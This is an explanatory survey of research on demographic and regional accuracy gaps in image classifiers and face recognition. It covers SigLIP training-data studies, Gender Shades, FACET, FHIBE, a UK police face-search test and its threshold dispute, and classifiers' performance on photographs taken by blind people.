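Models such as CLIP learn from images and captions collected from the web, and developers often keep only the English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured how this filtering affects recognition. They trained SigLIP, which matches images with text much as CLIP does, on English captions only, on captions in all languages, or on captions in all languages translated into English. They trained each version three times from different random starting points, using 10 billion examples each time.

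| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5% ± 0.5 | 48.8% ± 0.3 | 50.0% ± 0.7 |
| GeoDE | 91.8% ± 0.4 | 92.0% ± 0.1 | 92.8% ± 0.1 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% ± 0.5 | 46.2% ± 1.3 | 49.5% ± 1.2 |
| ImageNet | 70.4% ± 0.3 | 66.8% ± 0.2 | 68.2% ± 0.2 |

The intervals reflect how much the results varied between training runs, but not how much they might vary if the test set contained different homes or landmarks.

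The translated captions improved landmark recognition most. The English-only model, for instance, classified the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada. Accuracy on household objects rose by only 1 to 1.4 points on average, but on Dollar Street it rose more for poor homes. With English captions, accuracy was 29.9% for the poorest income group and 62.4% for the richest. Translated captions narrowed that gap from 32.5 points to 27.4. Some of the narrowing may have come from lower accuracy for the richest homes, since the translated data made the model less accurate on Dollar Street photographs from Europe and North America.

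A developer who looked only at ImageNet would choose the English captions, because they gave the best score there. Pouget and colleagues partly resolved this conflict by training a model on the translated data and then briefly on English captions. It matched the English-only version on ImageNet and was more than a point better on landmarks. The advantage of the global data on Dollar Street and GeoDE also held after a quality filter removed about 60% of the image-caption pairs.

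### From 1 billion to 100 billion images

If a shortage of images from poor regions causes the gap, collecting far more images from the web might help. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP models on 1, 10 or 100 billion image-text pairs, with almost no filtering. Each model was trained on 100 billion examples in total, so the smallest set was repeated about 100 times. The comparison tests the effect of more varied data with the amount of training held fixed.

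The paper gives accuracy in its main table of income groups and regions but error rates in most other tables, so Africa's 93.6% in one place and 6.4% in another are the same result. These are the accuracies of the largest model:

| Slice | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dollar Street, monthly income** | | | |
| Up to $200 | 32.3% | 33.9% | 34.1% |
| $200–685 | 44.9% | 46.3% | 48.2% |
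| $685–1,998 | 58.4% | 58.6% | 62.2% |
| Over $1,998 | 64.5% | 66.9% | 66.1% |
| Gap, from unrounded figures | 32.2 points | 33.0 points | 32.1 points |
| Ratio of highest to lowest error rate | 1.91 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| **GeoDE** | | | |
| Africa | 91.5% | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| Americas | 94.4% | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| East Asia | 94.7% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Europe | 95.2% | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| Southeast Asia | 94.1% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
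| West Asia | 94.5% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Gap, from unrounded figures | 3.6 points | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Ratio of highest to lowest error rate | 1.75 | 1.86 | 1.71 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training on 100 billion pairs tends to reduce disparity, but their results support this only weakly for income. From the smallest dataset to the largest, the Dollar Street gap fell from 32.5 to 29.0 points for the smallest model, rose from 29.7 to 30.4 for the middle one, and hardly changed for the largest.

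On GeoDE, the gap between Europe and Africa shrank for all three models. The two larger models improved in both regions, but the smallest model's gap shrank because its accuracy fell more in Europe (0.8 points) than in Africa (0.6 points).

The CLIP model that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested on GeoDE in 2023 had an error rate of 21.3% for Africa, 7.1 points higher than for Europe. The largest model trained on 100 billion pairs had an error rate of 6.4% for Africa, 2.7 points higher than for Europe. Users in Africa are much better off, but errors fell proportionally faster in Europe, so the ratio of Africa's error rate to Europe's rose from 1.5 to 1.7.

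The researchers also tried giving more weight to seven languages that are rare on the web, including Hindi and Swahili, so that each made up 1% of the training data. This made the models better at matching images with captions in those languages, but it had no consistent effect on recognising objects in Africa. There, the extra weight slightly raised the middle-sized model's accuracy when it was trained on 10 billion image-caption pairs, but lowered it from 93.5% to 92.5% with 100 billion.

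### Quality filters

Web captions often have little to do with their images, so developers use a program to discard poor matches. Wang and colleagues compared two such filters with an unfiltered sample of English captions. One filter was CLIP itself, and the other was a model they had trained on web data to spot mismatched captions. Each dataset had 5 billion pairs, and these are the accuracies of the middle-sized model after 30 billion training examples:

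| Slice | Unfiltered English | CLIP filter | Other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dollar Street, monthly income** | | | |
| Up to $200 | 33.0% | 32.1% | 33.3% |
| $200–685 | 44.7% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| $685–1,998 | 59.2% | 56.6% | 62.3% |
| Over $1,998 | 65.7% | 62.2% | 67.3% |
| Gap | 32.7 points | 30.1 points | 33.9 points |
| **GeoDE** | | | |
| Africa | 92.2% | 91.6% | 90.1% |
| Americas | 93.7% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
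| East Asia | 93.3% | 92.3% | 91.5% |
| Europe | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Southeast Asia | 94.0% | 92.7% | 92.9% |
| West Asia | 94.9% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Gap | 2.8 points | 2.4 points | 4.4 points |

The CLIP filter produced the smallest gaps on both test sets, but it also lowered accuracy in every income group and every region. An evaluator who reported only the gap would call it the fairest of the three. The filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 75.7% to 76.1%, so a developer who checked only that score would prefer it too.

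The other filter raised accuracy in all four income groups on Dollar Street but lowered it in all six regions on GeoDE, by 2 points in Africa and 0.3 in Europe. The warning that filtering harms recognition outside the West therefore holds for both filters on GeoDE, but only for the CLIP filter on Dollar Street.

### Income gaps in 27 ImageNet classifiers

A 2026 study gives a newer view of the income gap, though on a small sample. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, propose a score that predicts how well a classifier will cope with unfamiliar pictures. It compares the classifier's outputs for pairs of ImageNet pictures:

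STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference for pairs from the same category) / (average squared difference for pairs from different categories)

A score near 1 means the outputs depend mostly on the category and little on lighting, background or other details. Across 27 ImageNet classifiers, ranking by this score gave almost the same order as ranking by accuracy on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.87 for high-income homes and 0.78 for low-income homes, so the score predicts accuracy less well for the low-income group.

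Classifiers with higher scores tended to have larger income gaps in percentage points, with a correlation of 0.75. This resembles the pattern across regions in 2023. The relative gap tended to be smaller for these classifiers, but the correlation of −0.38 wasn't statistically significant. Mahbub and Biswas take this to mean that better designs help all income groups without closing the gap between them.

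That reading is plausible, but with 27 classifiers the result falls just short of significance at the 5% level, so the relative gap may also be narrowing slowly. The test set is also small. If half the photographs came from each income group and accuracy were around 50%, the margin of error on one classifier's gap would be about 5 percentage points.

### Recognising an object and guessing where it is

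A model might recognise a stove without knowing which country it is in, or identify the country from the kitchen walls without recognising the stove. Studies of cultural diversity often report both abilities together. To test the second, Pouget and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's image features, using a few photographs from each place, and had it guess where other photographs came from. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of test with ten photographs per place. Their largest model improved much more at guessing places than at recognising objects:

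| Task | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the object, Dollar Street | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Recognise the object, GeoDE | 94.0% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Guess the place, Dollar Street | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Guess the country, GeoDE | 43.1% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| Guess the world region, GeoDE | 45.4% | 52.4% | 55.3% |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion pairs raised accuracy on Dollar Street by 5.4 points for guessing places but only 1.2 points for recognising objects. The paper bases its claim of significant gains in cultural diversity on the combined results of both kinds of task and landmark recognition, and most of the improvement comes from guessing places. The earlier experiment with English captions had a similar result. With 25 photographs per country, training on all languages instead of only English raised accuracy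 at guessing the country in GeoDE from 23.2% to 37.1%, but raised accuracy at recognising objects by only 0.2 points.

Naming the culture that produced an object is closer to guessing a place than to recognising the object. In *Polytropos*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's image-and-text model GPT-4.1-mini to name the culture behind each of 374 objects from photographs. The objects came from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, and a second model judged whether each answer matched the museum's records.

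| Origin of the objects | Objects | Correct culture | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 75 | 80.0% | 70–87% |
| Ancient Mediterranean | 100 | 56.0% | 46–65% |
| Europe | 99 | 54.5% | 45–64% |
| Americas | 100 | 25.0% | 18–34% |

The 55-point gap between East Asia and the Americas is too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 12 points. The mix of objects also explains little of it. The East Asian group had no sculpture, but excluding sculpture would raise the figure for the Americas only to 28%.

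The labels probably matter more. Museums had recorded 99 of the 100 objects from the Americas as "American", and the model often classified American work as European. Calling an American portrait European is wrong about its origin but may be right about its style. Accuracy was 16% for American paintings and 48% for American metalwork.

Nobody asked the model in this test what the objects were, so the results aren't evidence that it fails to recognise a bowl or a portrait from the Americas. The museum objects also have no separate groups for sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The newest model in the study, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, worked only from written descriptions, so the results don't show how accurately it reads photographs from any region. STAMP's 27 classifiers are ImageNet networks, quite different from current multimodal assistants. Neither 2026 study measures how well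 those assistants recognise everyday objects in poor homes, or whether they do worse in Africa than in Europe.

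## What has slicing by gender, skin tone and age found?

Researchers who slice test sets by gender, skin tone and age have found gaps of more than 30 percentage points in some systems and almost none in others. Darker-skinned women had the worst results in several well-known tests, but which group does worst changes with the task. In face recognition, the size of the gap also depends heavily on the match threshold.

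### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that classify faces as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). The tests ran in April and May 2017.

The faces belonged to 1,270 members of six national parliaments. Buolamwini and Gebru wanted similar numbers of men and women and a wide range of skin tones, so they looked for parliaments with many women in countries where most people have either dark or light skin. They chose Rwanda, whose parliament had the world's highest share of women; Senegal and South Africa, the next African countries in the ranking; and Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Members of parliament are public figures, and their governments publish portraits that others may reuse.

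Three annotators, including both authors, labelled each person's gender and Fitzpatrick skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They judged gender from the person's name, title and appearance. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. These were the error rates:

| Slice | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
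| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The paper calls these figures one minus the positive predictive value (precision). But they are consistent with the overall error rates only if they are the share of each group that the service misclassified, so they are best read as misclassification rates.

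IBM's service classified 87.9% of all the faces correctly but misclassified more than a third of the darker-skinned women. An ordinary benchmark would have hidden more of this gap. In IJB-A, a US government face dataset, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. With that mix and the same error rates for each group, IBM's overall accuracy would have been about 95%.

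Darker-skinned women made up the smallest of the four slices, but 271 people are enough to establish a gap this large. IBM's service misclassified 94 of them, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 29% to 41% for the error rate. Face++ misclassified three of the 385 lighter-skinned men, which gives an interval of 0.3% to 2.3%.

Differences in photo quality are unlikely to explain most of the gap. About 263 of the 271 darker-skinned women sat in African parliaments, and most of the lighter-skinned people sat in European ones, whose portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and the members had a wide range of skin tones. The services misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker-skinned women there and none of the lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned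 women, so their true error rate could have been as high as 12%, but that is still well below the rates for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru add that skin tone may not be the direct cause either, because it could go along with face shapes, hairstyles or make-up that were rare in the training data.

The thresholds probably contributed too. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, so nearly all its errors on darker faces were women labelled as men. A different threshold would have misclassified fewer women and more men. Microsoft and Face++ customers couldn't make that change, because the services returned only a label. IBM also returned a confidence score, which was close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and often lower for darker-skinned women.

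### The 2019 re-test

All three companies updated their services within seven months of the audit. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the new versions on the same faces in August 2018. Overall error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and error for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 points. Since the highest error rate for darker-skinned women had been 34.7%, each new version must have misclassified at most 17% of them.

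They also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's service had an overall error rate of 8.7% and was wrong about 31.4% of darker-skinned women. The figures for Kairos, a smaller company, were 6.6% and 22.5%. The contrast suggests that the three companies named in the first audit acted because of the publicity, although they may have been planning updates anyway. The test photographs were also public by then, so a company could have tuned its service to them and may have improved less on other photographs.

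Amazon objected that the re-test measured facial analysis, which describes a face, and not face recognition, which identifies a person. It also complained that the researchers hadn't used its latest software. Amazon was right that the two tasks differ, and a gap in one doesn't establish a gap in the other, but it was selling the gender feature that the researchers tested. Its complaint about versions reflects a lasting weakness of outside audits, since their results can go out of date whenever a company updates its product.

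### FACET: recognising what people do

A photo search or captioning program is more likely to need to recognise a nurse or a guitarist than to guess someone's gender. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) at Meta built *FACET*, a test set for recognising such roles. It has 31,702 images of 49,551 people, each person labelled with one of 52 roles, mostly jobs, sports and arts.

Paid annotators labelled perceived gender presentation, age group, skin tone on the Monk scale, and details such as hair type and lighting. They labelled 67% of the people as more stereotypically male and 21% as more stereotypically female, and placed only 95 people outside those two groups. They placed only 5% in the oldest age group, over 65.

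The researchers tested CLIP on the roughly 21,000 images with a single labelled person. For each role, they compared recall (the true positive rate) between groups with at least 50 images. Recall was higher for male-looking people among gardeners (by 16.4 points), craftsmen (13.6) and labourers (10.3). It was higher for female-looking people among dancers (by 21.7 points), retailers (17.0), reporters (16.0) and nurses (12.9).

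Many of these gaps follow stereotypes, but higher recall doesn't always mean that a model recognises a group better. CLIP also wrongly labelled people as retailers 3.8 points more often when they looked female. It may have applied the label more readily to women, which would raise both their true and false positive rates. Gustafson and colleagues base their comparisons on recall because a false positive is hard to assign to a group in other tasks, such as finding people in a crowd.

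Chance could also explain some of the gaps, especially the largest of the 52. If a role had 50 images in each group and recall near 50%, the margin of error on the gap would be about 20 points.

By age, CLIP's five largest gaps in recall were:

| Role | Under 25 | 25 to 65 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 57.5% | 72.8% | 86.2% |
| Ball player | 60.6% | 75.5% | too few images |
| Guitarist | 70.3% | 80.2% | 65.5% |
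| Speaker | 17.6% | 28.5% | 30.6% |
| Labourer | 49.0% | 52.7% | 61.7% |

The youngest group had the lowest recall in four of these roles, but the oldest group had the lowest among guitarists. The pattern also depends on the model. In *FACET*, a network trained on ImageNet-21k recognised older painters best, by 21 points over young ones, while CLIP did slightly better on the young. Averaging over all roles would cancel out many of these differences, so the paper reports each role separately. The data are weakest for over-65s, with about 3,000 people across 52 roles, an average of fewer than 60 per role before images with several people are removed.

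For skin tone, Gustafson and colleagues report how well a program finds people in a picture and draws a box around them. They count a person as found if the program's box overlaps enough with an annotator's. They measure overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

| Overlap required | Lightest tone | Darkest tone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.4% | 96.5% | 1.9 points |
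| 75% | 85.0% | 80.4% | 4.6 points |

Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, found nearly everyone but drew less accurate boxes around people with the darkest skin. The true gap may be larger, because the skin-tone groups overlap. Each of three annotators chose at least two neighbouring tones for each person, and the researchers counted the person under every tone chosen, which makes the results for different tones more similar.

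The gap between skin tones also varied with hair. With the stricter overlap, the detector did 10.3 points better on bald people with light skin (tones 1 to 3) than on bald people with dark skin (tones 8 to 10). Among people with straight hair, it did 0.8 points better on those with dark skin.

### FHIBE: people who describe themselves

FACET's labels record how annotators perceived people who had never agreed to take part. FHIBE, Sony AI's collection of 10,318 images from 81 countries or areas, includes only people who consented, and they reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) explains that the team asked for pronouns rather than gender identity because people already share their pronouns in public, whereas revealing a gender identity can put some of them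 at risk. The team asked for ancestry rather than race because racial categories differ between countries.

About 45% of the collection's images come from Africa, compared with an estimated 3% of FACET's. It covers older people and those with the lightest skin less well. Dividing the images by age group, pronoun, detailed ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images, so the researchers compared only groups with at least ten people and applied a Bonferroni correction.

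They tested existing models on eight tasks, none of which is ordinary image classification: finding people, finding faces, locating joints, outlining bodies, labelling the parts of a face, verifying that two photographs show the same person, reconstructing a face and sharpening a blurred one. Across the tasks, the groups with the best results more often included people who were aged 18 to 29, had lighter skin or were of Asian ancestry, while the groups with the worst results more often included people who were over 50, had darker skin or were of African ancestry.

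Those are tendencies across many models, and individual results often go the other way. One face detector, RetinaFace, did worst on men of African ancestry with type II skin, while another, MTCNN, did best on women of African ancestry with type II skin. Face verification reverses the general pattern for skin tone. The table comes from the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* and shows how often three models accepted a genuine pair when they accepted 0.1% of pairs of strangers:

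| Slice | People | FaceNet | ArcFace | CurricularFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She/her | 719 | 60% | 87% | 97% |
| He/him | 795 | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| Darkest skin (type VI) | 412 | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| Lightest skin (type I) | 69 | 60% | 83% | 94% |
| Aged 18–29 | 895 | 79% | 96% | 98% |
| Aged 60 or over | 57 | 76% | 98% | 99% |
| African ancestry | 638 | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Asian ancestry | 689 | 76% | 92% | 94% |
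| European ancestry | 126 | 86% | 93% | 97% |

All three models did worse on people who use she/her, by 22 points with FaceNet but only 2 with CurricularFace. Results for the lightest skin type are uncertain because it includes only 69 people. A false match rate of 0.1% allows just three of its 3,000 pairs of strangers to match, so a few lookalikes could change the measured rate considerably. The table also can't show whether strangers in some groups match more often at a shared threshold, because false matches are held at 0.1% for each group.

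FHIBE's detailed labels let the researchers look for causes. They traced women's lower verification scores to their more varied hairstyles, and suggested that developers make models robust to changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more pictures of women. Face detectors did better on women than on men, partly because RetinaFace performed poorly on bald heads. Models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because they performed poorly on grey and white facial hair. These are correlations in photographs that people chose to submit, but they give developers more specific problems to fix than lower accuracy on older people.

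The detector tested on FACET did better on people with lighter skin, while detectors tested on FHIBE did better on people with darker skin. Xiang and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN made more errors when parts of the body were hidden. Among FHIBE images with most of the body visible, accuracy didn't differ significantly by skin tone. The opposite results may therefore be due to which people are partly hidden in each dataset, though a real difference is also harder to detect in this smaller set of images.

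Xiang and colleagues also tested two general models, CLIP and BLIP-2, which can answer questions about an image. They gave CLIP 16 descriptions to choose from, some that mentioned gender and some that didn't, such as "a photo of a person". CLIP chose a description without gender for 69% of people who use he/him but 38% of those who use she/her, as if men were the default. It often got gender wrong for people whose hair didn't fit the stereotype, such as long-haired men. BLIP-2's error rate on pronouns was five times as high for she/her as for he/him.

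The researchers asked BLIP-2 what crimes the person in each photograph had committed, although the photographs contained no information about this. The model gave an answer for 19% of the images. Answers to such questions contained words such as "murder" or "theft" more often when the person was of African or Asian ancestry, had darker skin or used he/him pronouns. Accuracy can't measure this kind of harm, since the question has no correct answer. Both models are several years old, so the rates may not apply to current assistants.

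### How a face search differs from classification

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories. A face search compares one photograph, called the probe, with every photograph in a database and returns the most similar faces. If the police set a similarity threshold, the search returns only faces that score above it, and it may return none.

Two rates describe the results. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches that return the right person when that person is in the database. The false positive identification rate is the share that return somebody when the person isn't in the database. A false positive mainly affects the person whose photograph the search returns, who could become a suspect.

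The size of the database matters because every extra face is another chance of a false match. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability f of passing the threshold, and the comparisons are independent, a database of N photographs gives

false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With 180,000 photographs, a rate of 2.7% requires f to be about one in 6.6 million. In a database of 19 million, the same f would produce a false match in about 94% of searches. Real comparisons aren't independent, since lookalikes tend to share an age, sex and ethnicity, but the formula shows why we can't assume a rate measured on a small database will hold for a large one.

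### The British police database test

British police forces run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds roughly 19 million custody photographs. In December 2025 the government published the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software used for these searches, version 5.5 of a product from the company Cognitec.

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers. Most were actors and extras, and the under-18s were police cadets. The volunteers defined their own ethnicity and gender. There were 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 53 Asian women, 45 Asian men, 82 white women, 86 white men and 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity. The database contained about 180,000 custody photographs, split equally between men and women of the three main groups. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database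 and 3,914 for people who weren't.

Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so there was almost no room for a gap. The differences appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold. These are the false positive identification rates:

| Slice | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
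| Black | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% |

At 0.8, the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. At 0.7, it was only about five times as high, but the gap had grown from 10 percentage points to 57. The ratio at 0.8 is unreliable because 0.04% of the roughly 1,600 searches for white people is about one false positive. The gap at 0.8 is still clear, since the laboratory gives the rate for Black women a standard error of 2.6 points, which puts it between about 5% and 15%.

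That standard error is twice what it would be if every search were independent. Judging by their share of the volunteers, the 60 Black women account for about 590 searches, but these provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones. This is presumably because some of the women resemble someone in the database, so several photographs of the same woman produce false matches.

The laboratory decided not to correct for multiple comparisons. The differences it found by ethnicity, and between Black women and Black men, would still be significant after a correction. The overall difference in false positive rates between women (3.8%) and men (1.5%) has a p-value of 0.025, which wouldn't be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six false positive comparisons.

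Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive, and with them the gap between groups, but the software then missed more people, and more in some groups than in others. It found 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of white and 86.9% of Black people who were in the database, and only 83.0% of Black men. A threshold of 0.85 looks better in this test than either 0.9 or the lower setting, because the software still found 97.4% of people and the differences in false positives were not statistically significant.

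Who gets wrongly listed also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory reweighted its searches that had no true match to reflect the demographics of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women then made up 9% of the top false matches but only about 1% of the arrests, while White men made up 29% of the false matches and 69% of the arrests. The calculation still used a database with equal numbers from each group, unlike the real one.

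### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council responded by raising the threshold. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

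That drop includes both correct and false matches, so it doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, moving from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only seven points of correct matches, but the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well lit. The loss would probably be larger with stills from security cameras. To judge the trade-off, the police would need to know how many of the missing matches were correct in each group.

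The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the chance of returning a true match at the operational setting at over 99%. In the laboratory's results, the rate is that high only at a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, which suggests that the threshold in use is in that range. There, the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. The *Summary* describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

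The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match, and that a match isn't evidence. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although nobody has counted the people questioned by mistake. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data regulator, called it disappointing that the ICO hadn't heard about the bias earlier.

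Cognitec responded, as Amazon had six years earlier, that the test covered old software, though the police were using that version. It told Biometric Update that later versions are more accurate and much less biased, which may be true (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

The Home Office has bought a replacement, which it says has settings with no significant demographic variation. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested an algorithm from Idemia, intended for the Home Office's new face-matching service, on the same photographs. With so few volunteers in each group, finding no significant variation is weak evidence that there is none. If false positives clustered as they did with the old software, the test would usually miss a true rate of 2% for Black women and zero for white women.

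The same difficulty arises in live face recognition, which compares passers-by on camera with a watchlist. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) describes two studies of its system, and both found that it identified Black men better than any other group. Researchers at Cambridge found the difference statistically significant, while the National Physical Laboratory did not. Black men had the lowest identification rate in the Cognitec test, so the direction of a gap in one product doesn't predict its direction in another. Thresholds matter here too. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, which covers a different test, reports no significant differences at 55 and 63, two of the three thresholds considered.

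### American tests of face recognition

NIST has tested far more products than the British laboratory, including 189 algorithms from 99 developers in its 2019 study. When the algorithms compared two photographs, false positive rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such difference between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training data matters. ID Tech Wire reports that in database searches, African American women were more likely than other groups to receive a false positive. The British test found the same for Black women six years later.

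By September 2026, Singal reports, different companies led several of NIST's benchmarks, but the disparities remained.

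## How well do image classifiers work for disabled people?

Image classifiers are less accurate on photographs taken by blind people than on ordinary web pictures, and they recognise white canes and Braille devices less often than everyday objects such as keys. Newer AI assistants do very well on clear photographs but make many mistakes when a picture is blurred, rotated or badly framed. Much less is known about how well classifiers recognise disabled people themselves, because few test sets label them.

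### How blind people's photographs differ

Most test sets use pictures from the web, where people post the ones they think are good enough to share. Blind people often take a photograph to find out what an object is or what its label says, and they can't look at the screen to check whether the object is in the frame.

The main collection of such photographs comes from VizWiz, a phone app released in 2011. Users took a picture and recorded a question about it, and people elsewhere sent back an answer. Over four years, 11,045 users asked 72,205 questions. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) published 31,173 of these questions from users who had agreed to share them. Paid workers judged that about 28% couldn't be answered from the picture.

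Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, had five workers look for flaws in each of 39,181 VizWiz photographs. At least two of the five reported bad framing in 55.6% of the photographs, blur in 41.0% and a rotated view in 17.5%. Only about 5% were too dark and another 5% too bright, but the workers couldn't recognise the content of just over 40% of these, compared with 8.3% of the rotated photographs and 14.8% of the whole collection.

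*ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of videos for testing apps that learn to recognise a user's own belongings. It uses video because a moving camera is more likely to catch the object, with less effort than repeated attempts at a photograph. The 77 blind and low-vision contributors supplied 3,822 videos of 486 objects, filming each object both alone ("clean" videos) and among other things ("clutter" videos). The published set leaves out another 20 contributors who didn't meet the requirements, for instance because they had filmed an object in only one of these ways. If these people found filming hardest, the published set is easier than real use.

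### ImageNet classifiers on VizWiz photographs

Bafghi and Gurari (2023), in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, tested 100 classifiers trained for ImageNet's categories on 8,900 VizWiz photographs. Workers had labelled each photograph with one or more of 200 categories, and an answer counted as correct if it matched any of that photograph's labels.

The most accurate classifier, VOLO, was right on 57.2% of the photographs, compared with 87.0% on ImageNet. Visible flaws explain little of this 30-point gap, since VOLO scored only 59.7% on photographs that workers had marked as having no flaws, and 51.8% on those with at least one. Methods designed to help classifiers cope with artificial blur and noise gave no advantage on these photographs, although training on more data helped a little.

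The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the photographer, because the two test sets also contain different objects. ImageNet covers 1,000 categories with the same number of test images in each, while the VizWiz set has between 4 and 1,311 images per category. This imbalance probably isn't the main cause of the difference in accuracy, since accuracy on the rarer categories was similar to overall accuracy on the VizWiz set.

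Some of the slices are also small. VOLO's accuracy was 40.8% when something obscured the view, but that slice has only 169 photographs, so the margin of error is about 7 points. The test leaves out many of the worst pictures, because Bafghi and Gurari started with photographs in which at least two people had named the object.

### Why CLIP does worse on blind people's pictures

*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP of different sizes, trained on between 1.4 million and 3.8 billion captioned images. On average, the models were 15.0 points less accurate on VizWiz and ORBIT than on two collections of web images, COCO and Open Images. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for one of the largest versions to 22.8 points for a small one trained on little data.

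One cause was the objects themselves. The researchers sorted ORBIT's objects into 55 that help blind people, such as guide canes and Braille displays, and 431 that anyone might use. CLIP had to pick the right name from 20 options. In a second experiment, it compared each picture with five example images of every object instead of using the names.

| Videos and method | Disability objects | Other objects | Gap |
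|---|---|---|---|
| Object alone, names only | 41.8% | 58.9% | 17.1 points |
| Object alone, five example images | 86.2% | 88.3% | 2.1 points |
| Among other things, names only | 25.8% | 50.9% | 25.1 points |
| Among other things, five example images | 54.5% | 69.1% | 14.6 points |

When the object was alone, the examples almost closed the gap. This suggests that CLIP could distinguish a Braille display from other devices but hadn't learned its name. Captions in three large training collections mentioned disability objects about 16 times less often than other objects. Training on more web data raised accuracy for both kinds of object but left the gap about the same. In cluttered scenes, five examples still left a gap of almost 15 points, and using 40 didn't narrow it further.

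The paper gives these accuracies a margin of error of 0.1 points because it treats hundreds of thousands of answers about the same 55 objects as independent. In the worst case, where all the answers about an object are right or wrong together, the margin on the 17-point gap would be about 14 points. The gap would still be significant, but its size would be very uncertain.

To separate the effects of different flaws, Massiceti and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates how much each one changes accuracy when the others stay the same:

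| Flaw | Effect in ORBIT | Effect in VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | −11 points | −1 point |
| Rotated view | −9 points | −8 points |
| Object partly hidden | −9 points | −14 points |
| Poor lighting | −23 points | −8 points |

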